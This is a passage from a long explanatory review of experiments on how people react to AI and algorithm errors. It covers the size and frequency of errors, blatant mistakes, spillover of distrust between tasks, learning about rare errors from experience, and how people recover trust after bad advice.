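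The large fault was also not rare. Erlei and colleagues made it occur half the time so that the errors would fit the payment rule from their pilot study. To average 12 units while occurring only once in ten rounds, a fault would have to be 120 units, more than three times what the 35-coin reward could cover. The result is better read as a comparison between an AI that is close half the time and one that almost never is. Diminishing sensitivity favours the first AI only slightly. With an α of 0.47, the average penalties on the easy crop are about 3.0 for the large fault and 3.3 for the moderate one.

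Participants also had to accept the AI's forecast unchanged or reject it. If a fault always adds about 12 units, a user who can edit the forecast could learn to subtract 12 and get an excellent forecast. An occasional fault is much harder to correct, so the frequent fault might do less damage when people can adjust the output.

### Who gives up on a faulty AI?

The minority who forecast worse than the faulty AI should have kept delegating to it. On the easy crop they mostly did, delegating about 55% of their forecasts, roughly the share that participants gave to an AI with no fault. Those who forecast better than the AI delegated only 20% under the large fault and 10% under the frequent fault. People with a workable rule seem to have had some idea whether they were better than the AI.

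On the hard crop, the weaker forecasters delegated 56% of their forecasts under the large fault and 55% under the frequent one. Participants with a faultless AI had delegated 78% and 71%. Erlei and colleagues think that people without any expertise can't judge their own accuracy well enough to know when a flawed AI is still better than they are, so they delegate less whether or not it makes sense. The true drop may be larger, because the comparison is between the weaker forecasters with a faulty AI and all participants with a faultless one, and weak forecasters might have delegated more than average to a faultless AI.

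### Two opposite lessons from one experiment

In their formal result on random errors, Erlei and colleagues find that algorithm aversion doesn't generally depend on whether errors are small and frequent or large and rare, although frequent noise may reduce this aversion on tasks where people have no expertise. Elsewhere in the paper, they make broader claims that conflict with each other.

In the introduction, they warn that fields with rare but high-impact randomness, such as medicine, may be especially prone to harmful algorithm aversion. That would lead a developer to worry most about rare large errors. But in the conclusion, they write that people "tend to punish continuous AI errors stronger than large but rare ones", which would make frequent moderate errors the greater concern.

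The warning about medicine draws on the hard crop, where people delegated less when the random errors were rare and large. The closing claim draws on the easy crop, where people delegated less when the AI's own fault was moderate and constant. The two claims can both be true, since random error affects the user's forecasts and a fault does not. But each depends on an estimate that only just reached significance on one of the two crops, and the "large but rare" faults in the closing claim occurred in every second round, so the formal result is a better guide to what the experiment found.

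### When a fault on one crop affects the other

The experiment mainly tested *choice independence*, the principle that a person's choice on one task should not depend on how the AI performs on an unrelated one. A farmer who would hand the easy crop to an AI that is excellent on both crops should also hand it to an AI that is equally good on the easy crop but poor on the hard one.

A fault on the hard crop made participants delegate the easy crop less, even though the AI's forecasts for the easy crop were equally good with or without the fault. Delegation of the easy crop fell from 46% to 35% under frequent random errors and from 52% to 41% under rare ones. The evidence is stronger for the drop under frequent errors. The drop under rare errors was significant in a direct comparison of the averages, but in the regression it was significant only with controls for numeracy and risk attitudes.

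Under rare random errors, participants delegated fewer easy forecasts to the AI when it had the fault on the hard crop, even though the fault did not significantly change their confidence in its easy forecasts or their estimates of how accurate those were. They rated the AI as less reliable and trustworthy overall, which may have affected their choices. Distrusting an AI on one task because it fails at another can be reasonable when its record on the first task is short, but participants had seen 30 rounds of its forecasts for each crop.

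A fault on the easy crop had a different effect. Under frequent random errors, delegation of the hard crop fell from 78% to 73%, which could be chance. Under rare ones, it rose from 71% to 82% even though general trust in the AI was lower, which surprised the researchers. Participants in that group had more confidence in the AI's forecasts for the hard crop. They may have divided the work, keeping the crop they could forecast better than the AI and delegating the other. There is no such obvious split when an AI is better than the person at every task.

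That idea doesn't explain why delegation rose under only one kind of random error. Delegation rose in the group where the random errors were rare and the AI's fault was moderate and constant, but not in the group where both were reversed, so the design can't separate the effects of the two. Erlei and colleagues attribute the rise to the type of fault in one place and to the type of random error in another, and either explanation could be right.

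The two crops were also very similar, so participants could easily have formed a single opinion of the AI's skill at forecasting water needs. They would be less likely to form a single opinion of an AI that both drives a car and predicts the weather.

### Follow-up studies

The same group later tested these spillovers between tasks with a real language model, a small version of Llama 3.1 (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025, *Mind the Gap!*). They asked 32 bilingual people in writing-related jobs to write two advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund with the model's help, one in English and one in Spanish. Half began in English and half in Spanish. The model was better in English on two of the three benchmarks the researchers checked.

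Writers who began in English used the text generator 28 times for their English advertisement, compared with 10 times for those who had already worked with it in Spanish. Writers who began in English also used it more for their Spanish advertisement than those who began in Spanish. The researchers conclude that people carried their experience in one language over to the other.

Each order had only 16 writers, and those who used the generator more in English also used it more in Spanish. A few keen users in one group could therefore have produced both differences, whatever order they worked in. The difference in use had no detectable effect on how much money the advertisements raised from readers.

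The 2026 experiment by Biswas and colleagues is larger and gives better evidence. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures, and participants did the three tasks in random order. Participants whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. Part of this could be because some people are more optimistic about AI in general. But when the researchers left participants' earlier estimates out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted what they expected on the next. General optimism can't explain that, because the order was random.

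Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied classification tasks in which people were familiar with only some of the material. According to Biswas and colleagues, people judged how far to trust the AI on unfamiliar material by how well it had done on familiar material. This fits the lower trust ratings in the crop experiment, but not the finding that people delegated the hard crop more often, which has not been repeated so far in these studies.

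None of the follow-ups repeats the comparison between frequent moderate errors and rare large ones. In the 2026 experiment, each answer was either right or wrong, so errors did not vary in size, and the AI differed between tasks only in how often it was wrong. *Navigating AI Errors*, a conference paper on human-AI teams published in July 2026, notes that little earlier research has compared patterns of AI error.

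## When does a single large or obvious mistake drive users away?

A person with diminishing sensitivity to error still minds large errors more than small ones. With an α of 0.47, the value that matched Dietvorst's petal ratings, a miss of 20 degrees is about three times as bad as a miss of 2. This person would therefore like a forecaster less if its misses grew larger but stayed equally frequent. It would count against the theory only if one large miss put people off more than many moderate misses that add up to the same total.

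A large miss could do that much harm because its consequences are serious, as when an unforecast frost kills a crop. Another possible reason is that people notice a large miss but overlook errors of a degree or two. Or they might take it as a sign that the forecaster doesn't understand the weather, and so doubt its other forecasts too. There is some evidence for each explanation, but most experiments change more than one of these things at once.

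### Larger errors and the human alternative

In *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), which MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy summarised, participants in two experiments chose between an AI and a human forecaster for a statistical prediction task. Their aversion to the AI disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human's became larger.

According to a fuller abstract of *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, the researchers told participants about a previous error by the AI or the human. Participants rejected the AI when its error was larger than the one they expected from a human, not merely when it did worse than they expected of an AI. They did not abandon the AI when the feedback implied that it and the human had made the same error.

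Suppose a shop owner expects an AI's weekly sales forecasts to be off by 4 units and a human planner's to be off by 8. If the owner learns that the AI was off by 6, they will be disappointed, but the AI will still look better than the planner. If the AI was off by 12, the planner will look better.

This result fits poorly with another explanation of why errors do so much damage. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes a "perfect automation" schema, in which people expect automation to be flawless and so give its errors too much weight. If participants had held the AI to that standard, even a small error should have put them off.

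The experiments varied the size of the error without holding the average error constant, so they can't show whether people prefer frequent moderate errors to rare large ones. Anyone who wants accurate forecasts would be less willing to use an AI with a larger past error, whether their α is 0.5 or 2.

The researchers think participants updated their beliefs "quite rationally". How rational switching is depends on what the reported error represents. An average over hundreds of forecasts should largely replace the shop owner's guess, but a single miss should not. If the owner's expectation of 4 deserves as much weight as nine past forecasts, one miss of 12 raises it only to (9 × 4 + 12)/10, or 4.8. The AI would have to miss by more than 44 on that forecast before the planner became the better choice.

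The equal-error result also seems to conflict with the claim by Dietvorst and colleagues that people lose confidence in algorithms more quickly than in humans after seeing them make the same mistake. Both can be true if people start out more confident in the algorithm. In the 2015 admissions task, people's confidence in the model started higher than their confidence in their own forecasts and fell further, so the two ended up almost level.

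Prahl and Van Swol's earlier paper, *Understanding algorithm aversion*, also found that after receiving bad advice, participants reduced their use of automated advice more than their use of human advice. They did not generally use human advice more than automated advice.

### Mistakes that anyone can spot

Errors of the same size can differ greatly in how obvious they are. If a model ranks the US states by airline passengers and puts California 20 places too low, most Americans will see that something is wrong, but few would notice the same error for Kentucky.

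In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman call a mistake "blatant" if even people with limited expertise confidently recognise it. Shvartsman presented their four experiments at the 2026 International Meeting on Experimental and Behavioral Social Sciences.

In Experiment 2, people decided whether to adopt a predictive model for a numerical estimation task. Blatant mistakes deterred them more than mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot. Experiment 4 found the same with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on a reasoning task. In both experiments, people avoided a person who had made a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm that had made the same one. This is hard to reconcile with the larger drop for automated advice that Prahl and Van Swol found, unless people treat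 humans and machines differently mainly when mistakes are less obvious.

Experiment 3 directly replicated an influential study of algorithm aversion, and its results suggest that blatant mistakes contributed to the aversion in that study too. In older studies where people watched a model make forecasts and then rejected it, they may have been reacting to a few conspicuous errors rather than to the whole record. The abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is unclear how much of the aversion these mistakes explain.

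Large errors are often blatant, but some are hard to notice, and small errors can be blatant too. If a scheduling assistant books a meeting for 30 February, the date is only a day or two out, but everyone can see the mistake. If an AI system overestimates the cost of a bridge by £50 million, most people would never notice. If users leave because errors are blatant rather than large, neither the average size of a system's errors nor the size of its largest one is a good guide to how many users it will lose.

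In Experiment 1, Müller-Trede and colleagues found that participants avoided an algorithm that made blatant mistakes, but less so when the researchers increased the participants' expertise. This may be because novices can check an algorithm only on easy cases, so if it fails there, they have seen it fail on nearly everything they could check. People with more expertise can also recognise good answers to hard questions and weigh those against the mistakes.

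Automation researchers had compared failures on easy and difficult tasks much earlier. In one experiment, people searched for targets with an automated aid that missed some of them, either on easy trials or on difficult ones. People who had seen the aid miss easy targets trusted it less, and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials. The same thing happened in a second experiment, which also varied whether the aid missed targets or raised false alarms.

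Failures on difficult tasks may damage trust less because the person is struggling too. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes two opposing effects of making a task harder. People who find the task difficult may depend more on the automation, even when they would do better alone. But the automation also makes more errors, and if those errors are obvious, people may trust it less. When automation fails only on easy tasks, people see the errors but feel no greater need for help.

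However, people don't always reject a plainly wrong answer. IÉSEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?* describes three experiments on how people respond to AI recommendations after an unexpected event. When events went as expected, people tended to dismiss AI suggestions that contradicted their view, often assuming the AI was malfunctioning. After a surprise, they tended to assume the AI was right and that they had failed to understand it. This blind reliance was even stronger when the AI's output was clearly wrong or absurd.

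The IÉSEG experiments and those on blatant mistakes are compatible if people's reactions depend on how confident they are in their own judgement. A mistake is blatant only if people *confidently* recognise it, and a surprise reduces that confidence. For example, a forecast of 45 degrees Celsius for January in Oslo looks ridiculous in a normal winter, but after a week of unexplained record heat, some people might look for a reason to believe it.

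### What one mistake suggests about the rest

An obvious mistake can be a sensible reason to doubt a system's other answers. Suppose a user thinks a new forecasting model is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound model gets 1% of easy cases and 30% of hard cases wrong, while a faulty one gets 20% of easy cases and 45% of hard cases wrong. One mistake on a hard case raises the probability that the model is faulty from 50% to 60%, while one on an easy case raises it to 95%, even if the two mistakes are the same size.

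The calculation assumes that cases easy for people are also easy for a sound model, which is often untrue of chatbots. A user who wrongly assumes this will abandon some good systems over mistakes that reveal little about how well those systems do other work.

How long people expect a fault to last matters too. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that people tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from their mistakes. Drawing attention to an algorithm's ability to learn reduced the aversion. This fits Dietvorst's hunch that people would be more forgiving of machine-learning systems than of fixed formulas. It also explains how one mistake could do lasting harm, since people who think an algorithm can't learn will expect it to repeat the error whenever the same situation comes up. (The harm also depends on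 timing: *When Algorithms Err* (2023) found that a substantial error did more lasting damage when users had only just started with an algorithm.)

In two experiments reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Moray had people run a simulated factory. The operators based their trust mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence significantly reduced that trust, even when it didn't affect the factory's overall performance.

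Distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component in the same plant. Operators used the automation they trusted and preferred manual control where they distrusted it, so their trust ratings matched their behaviour in this case.

A later replication found weaker effects. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Lee (2020) rebuilt the plant, which pasteurised milk by heating it to between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius. The plant recirculated milk below this range and discarded milk above it. Operators tried to pasteurise as much milk as possible, and could set the pump themselves or leave it on automatic.

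Lee varied two possible faults. The pump either delivered the requested flow, always delivered 10% too much, or varied randomly around the request with a standard deviation of 2%. The display showed the true flow, a figure 10% too high or a randomly wrong figure. Each operator worked with all nine combinations. The averages below combine Lee's results for each version of the pump and the display:

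| Version of the plant | Trust in the pump (0 to 100) | Milk successfully pasteurised |
|---|---|---|
| Pump exact | 80.3 | 95.1% |
| Pump always 10% high | 76.3 | 90.8% |
| Pump varies randomly | 80.3 | 94.9% |
| Display correct | 83.0 | 93.5% |
| Display always 10% high | 79.0 | 94.4% |
| Display varies randomly | 74.9 | 92.8% |

The pump that always delivered too much wasted the most milk, but the pump's faults had no significant overall effect on trust. The display that was wrong at random reduced trust by 8 points compared with the correct one, although the amount of pasteurised milk barely changed. People may dislike a faulty display out of proportion to the harm it does because they need it to check everything else.

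Lee had predicted, in line with Muir and Moray's findings, that random faults would hurt trust more than constant ones, because operators can learn to expect a constant fault. Someone whose pump always delivers 10% too much can ask for about 9% less. The display results somewhat support this prediction, but the pump results don't. However, the pump's constant fault was about six times as large as its average random one, so the pump comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of predictability.

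The replication had only twelve students, and Lee excluded three who let the plant crash. Trust in the pump that always delivered too much fell by 4 points, which could be a real effect that a sample of nine was too small to confirm. After a further version with engineering students, Lee concluded that system failures and their type may have relatively small effects on trust in this kind of task. The original finding, that any sign of incompetence reduces trust, therefore looks too strong as a general rule.

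### Do higher stakes make people prefer a human?

The harm an error does depends on the decision as well as on the size of the error. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, tested whether people avoid algorithms more when a mistake could be serious. They expected people to avoid them less, reasoning that people think harder about important decisions and would notice that the algorithm was better.

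The 143 participants were students at a German university. Each played a business owner who had to choose between an algorithm and human experts to provide a service. Participants knew that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%. They received €2 for taking part and another €4 if the service succeeded, and they drew a playing card to determine whether it did. Choosing the experts therefore cost them 40 cents on average, whatever the service was.

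| Service | Seriousness (0 to 10) | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating MRI scans | 9.42 | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Driving | 8.88 | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.68 | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| Choosing recipes | 7.87 | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Matching people for dates | 6.33 | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.52 | 19 of 25 (76%) |

Across the three more serious services, 51% of participants chose the algorithm, compared with 71% across the three less serious ones. Each extra point in participants' own ratings of seriousness lowered the probability of choosing the algorithm by about 4 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.5 to 7. Filiz and colleagues call this the "tragedy of algorithm aversion", because people avoid the better option most often where mistakes do the most harm.

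The researchers acknowledge that the services differ in more than their stakes. To look for other explanations, they split the six services into two groups of three in all ten possible ways. The split by seriousness produced the largest difference. The next largest came from separating services that algorithms already commonly perform (MRI evaluation, dating and weather) from the rest, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

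These two splits differ only in where they put MRI scans and recipes. Thirteen people chose the algorithm for the scans and 14 chose it for the recipes, so the case for stakes over familiarity with the technology rests on a very small difference. A better test, which Filiz and colleagues suggest for future work, would vary the seriousness within one service, for example by comparing scans for a minor injury with scans for cancer.

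Earlier findings on stakes were mixed. *To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) examined reactions to algorithms' errors. According to Filiz and colleagues, the study varied how serious the consequences were, including cases where an algorithm wrongly denied someone a job or a loan, and found no effect. One of its measures was how strongly participants demanded that someone improve the algorithm. A person might demand improvement just as strongly after a trivial error as after a serious one, but still be more reluctant to hand over a serious decision, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

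Participants in the German study did not see the algorithm make any mistakes, but they may have imagined them. *To Err is (Not) Human* (Escoe, Vanbergen and Irmak, 2022) found that consumers believe AI makes fewer errors in total than humans but is more likely to make a severe one. So people already expect something like rare large errors from AI before they have seen its record.

That belief could produce the German result. The algorithm fails 30% of the time and the experts 40%, so someone who cares about the harm done would prefer the experts if an algorithm's failure seemed more than a third worse than a human's. It is much easier to imagine a machine misreading a scan disastrously, in a way no doctor would, than to imagine a disastrously bad recipe. Filiz and colleagues did not ask participants how severe they expected the failures to be, so this explanation remains untested.

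The money at stake was also the same for every service, and nobody's scan or court case depended on the choice. In real work, an error can create problems that the user has to deal with. According to earlier research cited in *Understanding Is Key*, a study of rail operators, an operator who is already overloaded is more likely to stop using automation if its wrong decision causes further problems.

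### Separating cost, visibility and competence

A larger reported error suggests both that relying on an AI will lead to worse results and that the AI is less competent, so the experiments in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* can't separate those two explanations. The experiments on blatant mistakes come closer, because they compare blatant mistakes with less obvious ones that are equally wrong. If equally wrong mistakes also do equal harm, harm can't explain why the blatant ones put people off more. But a blatant mistake is both easier to notice and stronger evidence of incompetence, so either could explain the difference.

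Telling people the correct answers would help to separate noticing a mistake from drawing conclusions about it. They may otherwise overlook a subtle mistake, in which case it can't affect their choice. If they knew the answers, they would notice subtle and blatant mistakes alike. A stronger reaction to the blatant ones would then probably be due to what those mistakes suggest about the algorithm.

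The target-detection experiments provide some evidence that people draw such conclusions. People who had seen the aid fail on easy trials also distrusted it on difficult ones, although they could have ignored it only on the easy trials, where they needed little help. Muir and Moray's result also supports this, since some of the faults that reduced trust did not affect the plant's performance. The German experiment changed the imagined consequences of failure without showing anyone a mistake. It is the best evidence here that the consequences matter by themselves, although the participants may also have doubted that an algorithm could really drive or judge a criminal case.

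A person with diminishing sensitivity to error size can still abandon a forecaster after one large miss if the miss raises doubts about its competence. In the temperature example, a person with an α of 0.47 gives the steady forecaster an average penalty of 1.39 and the mostly exact one 0.41, and so prefers the mostly exact one. But suppose that after its 20-degree miss, this person suspects it has broken and will miss by 20 degrees every day, which would carry an average penalty of 4.09. If the person thinks the chance of this is more than about 27%, the steady forecaster becomes the better choice.

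An experiment could test this by varying the explanation for a large miss. Some participants would learn that a faulty thermometer had given the forecaster a wrong reading and that engineers had since replaced it, while others would get no explanation. The miss would be equally large and visible for both groups, with the same consequences, so if the first group used the forecaster more, the difference would show how much of the drop in use came from doubts about future forecasts.

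## How well do people learn about rare errors from experience?

A large mistake can deter only the people who know about it. Suppose a system makes serious errors at random, in one output out of 100 on average. Someone who has seen 20 outputs has an 82% chance (0.99^20) of having encountered no errors. If the errors occur in one output out of five, that chance is about 1% (0.8^20).

| How often the error occurs | Chance of seeing none in 10 outputs | In 20 outputs | In 100 outputs |
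|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 11% | 1% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 12% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 98% | 90% |

A user needs to see 69 outputs to have an even chance of encountering an error that occurs in 1 of every 100, and 299 to have a 95% chance. Users may therefore keep trusting a system that makes rare errors simply because they haven't encountered one yet.

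This can make rare large errors look better than frequent moderate ones, even to people who hate large errors. For example, one sales model might be off by 1 loaf every day, while another is exact on 99 days in 100 and off by 100 loaves on the other. Both have a mean absolute error of 1. After 20 days, everyone using the first model has seen an average error of 1. Of the people using the second, 82% have seen no errors, and nearly all the rest have seen one miss and an average error of 5. Someone who judges by squared error should strongly prefer the first model, but after 20 days would probably choose the second.

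Clustered errors are even harder to learn about. If the second model fails only when it snows, a baker who starts using it in May could see 150 exact forecasts and still know nothing about its weakness.

### Odds that people read and odds that they sample

Psychologists distinguish between *decisions from description*, in which people are told the odds, and *decisions from experience*, in which they learn them by seeing outcomes. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two in an experiment with 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half could click two buttons, for free and as often as they liked, to see what each paid. Everyone then chose one option to play for real money.

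In four of the six problems, one option was certain. About 25 students in each group faced each problem.

| Certain option | Gamble | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 3 | 80% chance of winning 4 | 36% | 88% |
| Lose 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Lose 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | 72% | 44% |
| Win 3 | 10% chance of winning 32 | 48% | 20% |

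The second row closely resembles a choice between the steady forecaster and the mostly exact one. Losing 3 every time is like a frequent moderate error, and losing 32 one time in ten is like a rare large one. Most students who read the odds chose the sure loss, but most of those who sampled risked the large one, although that option was slightly worse on average.

Sampling also made people less willing to gamble on a rare large win, so it didn't simply make them bolder. In both cases, students who had sampled acted as if the rare outcome were less likely than it was. Those who read the odds tended to act as if it were more likely, as prospect theory predicts. That theory, the best-known account of how people choose when they know the odds, holds that they give unlikely outcomes too much weight.

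### Small samples or underweighting?

People who sampled may have chosen as they did because they saw too few outcomes to learn the true odds, or because they saw enough but gave the rare outcome too little weight. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes a dispute over which explanation is right. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that small samples were responsible, while Hertwig's group had called for a separate theory of decisions from experience.

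Small samples mattered. The students drew a median of only 15 outcomes per problem, about seven from each button, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. Hertwig and his co-authors explain why this is normal. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from an option that gives the rare outcome 1 time in 10, 285 will see it exactly twice, the expected number, 323 will see it more often, and 392 will see it once or never.

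In the problem with the rare loss of 32, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected chose the gamble, compared with six of the 13 (46%) who saw it at least as often as expected. That 46% is not far from the 36% among students who read the odds, so luck in sampling could explain most of the difference between the students who sampled and those who read the odds in this problem, though the groups are too small to be sure.

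The students also seem to have given more weight to later draws. The average payoffs in the second half of their draws predicted 75% of their choices, compared with 59% for the first half. People who favor recent evidence give less weight to rare errors, even after seeing many outputs, because the last few probably contained none.

A much larger body of evidence supports both explanations, especially the one based on small samples. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Participants who could sample freely drew a median of 20 outcomes and missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of cases. In those cases, 89% of choices still went to the option with the better average in the person's own sample, which was a sensible use of incomplete evidence.

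On average, people who sampled were 9.7 percentage points more likely than people who read the odds to choose as if the rare outcome mattered less. The average difference was much larger, at 36 points, in the 2004 experiment, which measured it a little differently.

Small samples can't be the only cause. Wulff and colleagues found that a gap remained across 3,681 choices in which a person's sample happened to come within 10% of the true odds. It also remained in most experiments designed to shrink or remove sampling error, with an average of 14.8 points and a range of 3.5 to 26.1. Some of those designs had side effects. For example, making people draw 100 times takes away their choice of when to stop.

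The gap also depended heavily on the kind of choice. When people chose between a certain option and a gamble, it was about 20 points and grew as the rare outcome became rarer. When they chose between two gambles, it almost disappeared by the same measure, though a smaller gap remained by a second measure. This limits how far the research applies to forecasting, because most real forecasters miss by varying amounts, so choosing between them is more like choosing between two gambles. Only a forecaster with a constant error, such as one that is always off by 2 degrees, resembles a certain option. Users would still fail to account for errors they had not yet seen, but any further tendency to underweight the errors they had seen might be small.

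### What laboratory participants see

Experiments on error patterns usually show people the rare errors. In Dietvorst's Study 3a, everyone saw all nine practice trials, including the one in which both models made a large error. If that error had instead occurred at random, with a 1 in 9 chance on each trial, about 35% of participants would never have seen it during practice. Erlei and colleagues went further and showed participants a table and a graph of past errors before practice began.

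Participants who see a chart of a system's errors know far more about its rare errors than a new user does. The chart is close to a description of the odds, and people tend to give unlikely outcomes more weight when the odds are described than when they learn them from experience. So a laboratory finding that people dislike rare large errors might not predict what they do in their first few weeks with a system. It might better predict the behaviour of a company that reads an audit before buying a system.

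Ordinary users also don't check every output. Someone who sees 20 outputs but checks only four has a 96% chance of missing an error that occurs in 1 in 100 outputs and can only be found by checking. Skipping checks also causes people to miss moderate errors, perhaps even more so, since they can notice a blatant mistake without checking.

Users can hear from colleagues or the news about errors they haven't experienced themselves. They may also start out suspicious, since Escoe and her co-authors found that consumers expected AI to make more severe errors than humans. In the sampling experiments, by contrast, people began with two unlabelled buttons and had no reason to suspect either one.

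### Early and late errors

If an AI system makes an error in 1 of 100 outputs on average, about 5% of users will see one in their first five outputs, while most will see dozens of good outputs first. If early errors reduce trust more than later ones, two people using the same system could form very different opinions of it by luck. Luck matters less when errors are frequent and moderate, because nearly everyone sees them early.

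In the two experiments of *When Algorithms Err*, Kim, Yang and Zhang found that early errors did more lasting damage than late ones, and that reliance after a substantial error depended on how people used the algorithm to make their decision. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, which summarizes Kim's research on error timing, reports that users lost trust after early errors even if the AI was accurate afterwards, but generally forgave late ones. Users who could adjust how much they depended on the AI were more satisfied and more willing to rely on it.

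An early error can reasonably lower trust more at first, because there are fewer accurate forecasts to offset it. If the mostly exact forecaster misses by 20 degrees on the second day, its average error so far is 10 degrees. If it misses by 20 on the hundredth day, after 99 exact forecasts, the average is 0.2. But this can't justify a lasting difference in trust, because two people who have seen the same 100 forecasts in a different order have seen the same average error. And if the system might be improving, a mistake at the beginning should worry them less than one at the end.

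Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 people evaluate 14 legal cases before and after receiving algorithmic advice, and trust fell significantly after late errors as well as early ones. Experiments with robots have found conflicting results, and in some of them late failures reduced trust more than early ones. Part of the disagreement may come from when researchers ask about trust. If they ask at the end of a session, people who saw a late failure have had less time to regain trust than people who saw an early one.

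### Recovery after bad advice

Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, gave people bad advice in the first of ten rounds and good advice in the other nine. Participants managed flood protection on a river. In each round they forecast the water level, saw advice from either "an algorithm" or "an expert", and could revise their forecast before learning the true level. Both groups received the same numbers. Participants lost 50 tokens for every centimetre of error, and anyone who followed the bad advice lost 30% of their starting tokens.

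The researchers found no sign that people turned away from the algorithm more sharply than from the expert, though they had expected this. The change in the weight people gave to advice between the first and second rounds differed between the groups by less than 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 14 points, so the estimate can't rule out a substantial difference in either direction. Chacon, Kausel and Reyes, like Prahl and Van Swol, did find a sharper drop for algorithms.

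From the second round to the tenth, the weight participants put on the algorithm's advice recovered by 28 points more than the weight they put on the expert's (standard error 15). The difference wasn't significant at the 5% level until the researchers controlled for participants' initial expectations, which raised the estimate to 32 points. Because the analysis compared only the second and last rounds, it doesn't show how many good forecasts people needed before they relied on the algorithm again.

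Participants may simply have learned over nine good rounds that the algorithm was useful, rather than recovering from the bad advice. Everyone received bad advice first, so there was no comparison group to show how much reliance would have changed without it. The display also made recovery easier than it would often be in practice, because it showed the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods and kept its earlier forecasts on the screen. Only 87 people remained after exclusions, and fewer had usable data for the main comparisons.

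Still, one severe error at the start did not make people permanently unwilling to take the algorithm's advice. However, they had to see that advice in every round, even if they ignored it. Someone who deletes a weather app after a bad first week no longer sees its forecasts, so they can't regain trust in it that way.

### When rejecting advice hides the answer

Some decisions determine whether anyone finds out if the advice was right. A doctor who orders a biopsy learns whether the patient had the disease, but one who decides against it may never know. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models mathematically how this affects trust. In the model, a decision maker repeatedly compares their own judgement with a machine's recommendation, without knowing whether the machine is better than they are. They update their opinion of the machine only when they act, because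 otherwise they don't learn the truth.

For example, suppose a better machine detects 90% of diseased patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. A worse machine detects 70% and wrongly flags 20%. The doctor has the better one but doesn't know it, and 100 of her next 1,000 patients have the disease. If she follows the machine, she orders biopsies for 90 patients who have the disease and 90 who don't.

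Each correct flag multiplies the odds that she has the better machine by 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, because the better machine is that much more likely to produce one. A false alarm is half as likely from the better machine, so each one halves the odds. After equal numbers of both, her opinion of the machine falls. The machine also correctly cleared 810 healthy patients. Knowing this would have been more than enough to restore her opinion, but nobody biopsied those patients, so she never learned that the machine was right about them.

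When the doctor's trust in the machine falls low enough, she goes back to her own judgement. She then orders biopsies for some patients whom the machine had cleared, and often finds that it was right. Her trust rises until she follows the machine again, and then false alarms start to lower it. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that her belief will waver like this forever if the disease is rare enough, which with the numbers above means a rate of up to about 23%. At higher rates, she eventually becomes sure that the machine is better.

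She can also make the opposite mistake. If she has the worse machine and more than about 44% of patients have the disease, she may become convinced that it is the better one, because its flags are usually correct and she never checks the diseased patients it clears.

The proofs depend on the doctor learning nothing from patients she leaves alone. A more careful doctor might notice that the machine flags fewer people than a bad machine would. The researchers also tested no real doctors, so the headline of the news report *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* is stronger than a model can support. They showed only that people could override a better machine indefinitely without any initial prejudice against it.

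This problem arises when a manager rejects a job applicant or a bank refuses a loan. It doesn't arise in the same way with weather forecasts, since people who ignore a forecast still find out the temperature. A milder version affects anyone who stops using a system. People who overrate a system keep using it and will probably see its errors eventually, but those who underrate it because of an unlucky start may quit before learning that the error was rare.

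Showing people how rejected advice turned out may not be enough to correct them. In Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues' *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2024), participants played rock-paper-scissors in sets of 50 rounds. They made a provisional choice, saw an algorithm's recommendation, then kept their choice or switched. After each round they could see what both choices would have earned, but rejecting advice still consistently made them more likely to reject it again. The effect of accepting advice depended on the result. People used the advice too little, particularly after early errors, and relied on it more after early successes.

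Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case, because an algorithm that predicts human moves will often be wrong. But Gill and colleagues also cite a field study in which store managers kept their original attitudes toward an algorithm even after it produced good outcomes.

### Practice with good and poor algorithms

To judge whether an algorithm's errors are tolerable, people also need to know how large their own would be. Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, had 288 students at Osaka University forecast share prices 30 days ahead from graphs of the previous year. Some received advice from a good algorithm, with an average error of 4.9%, and others from a poor one, with an average error of 18.4%. Both groups were told their algorithm's average error.

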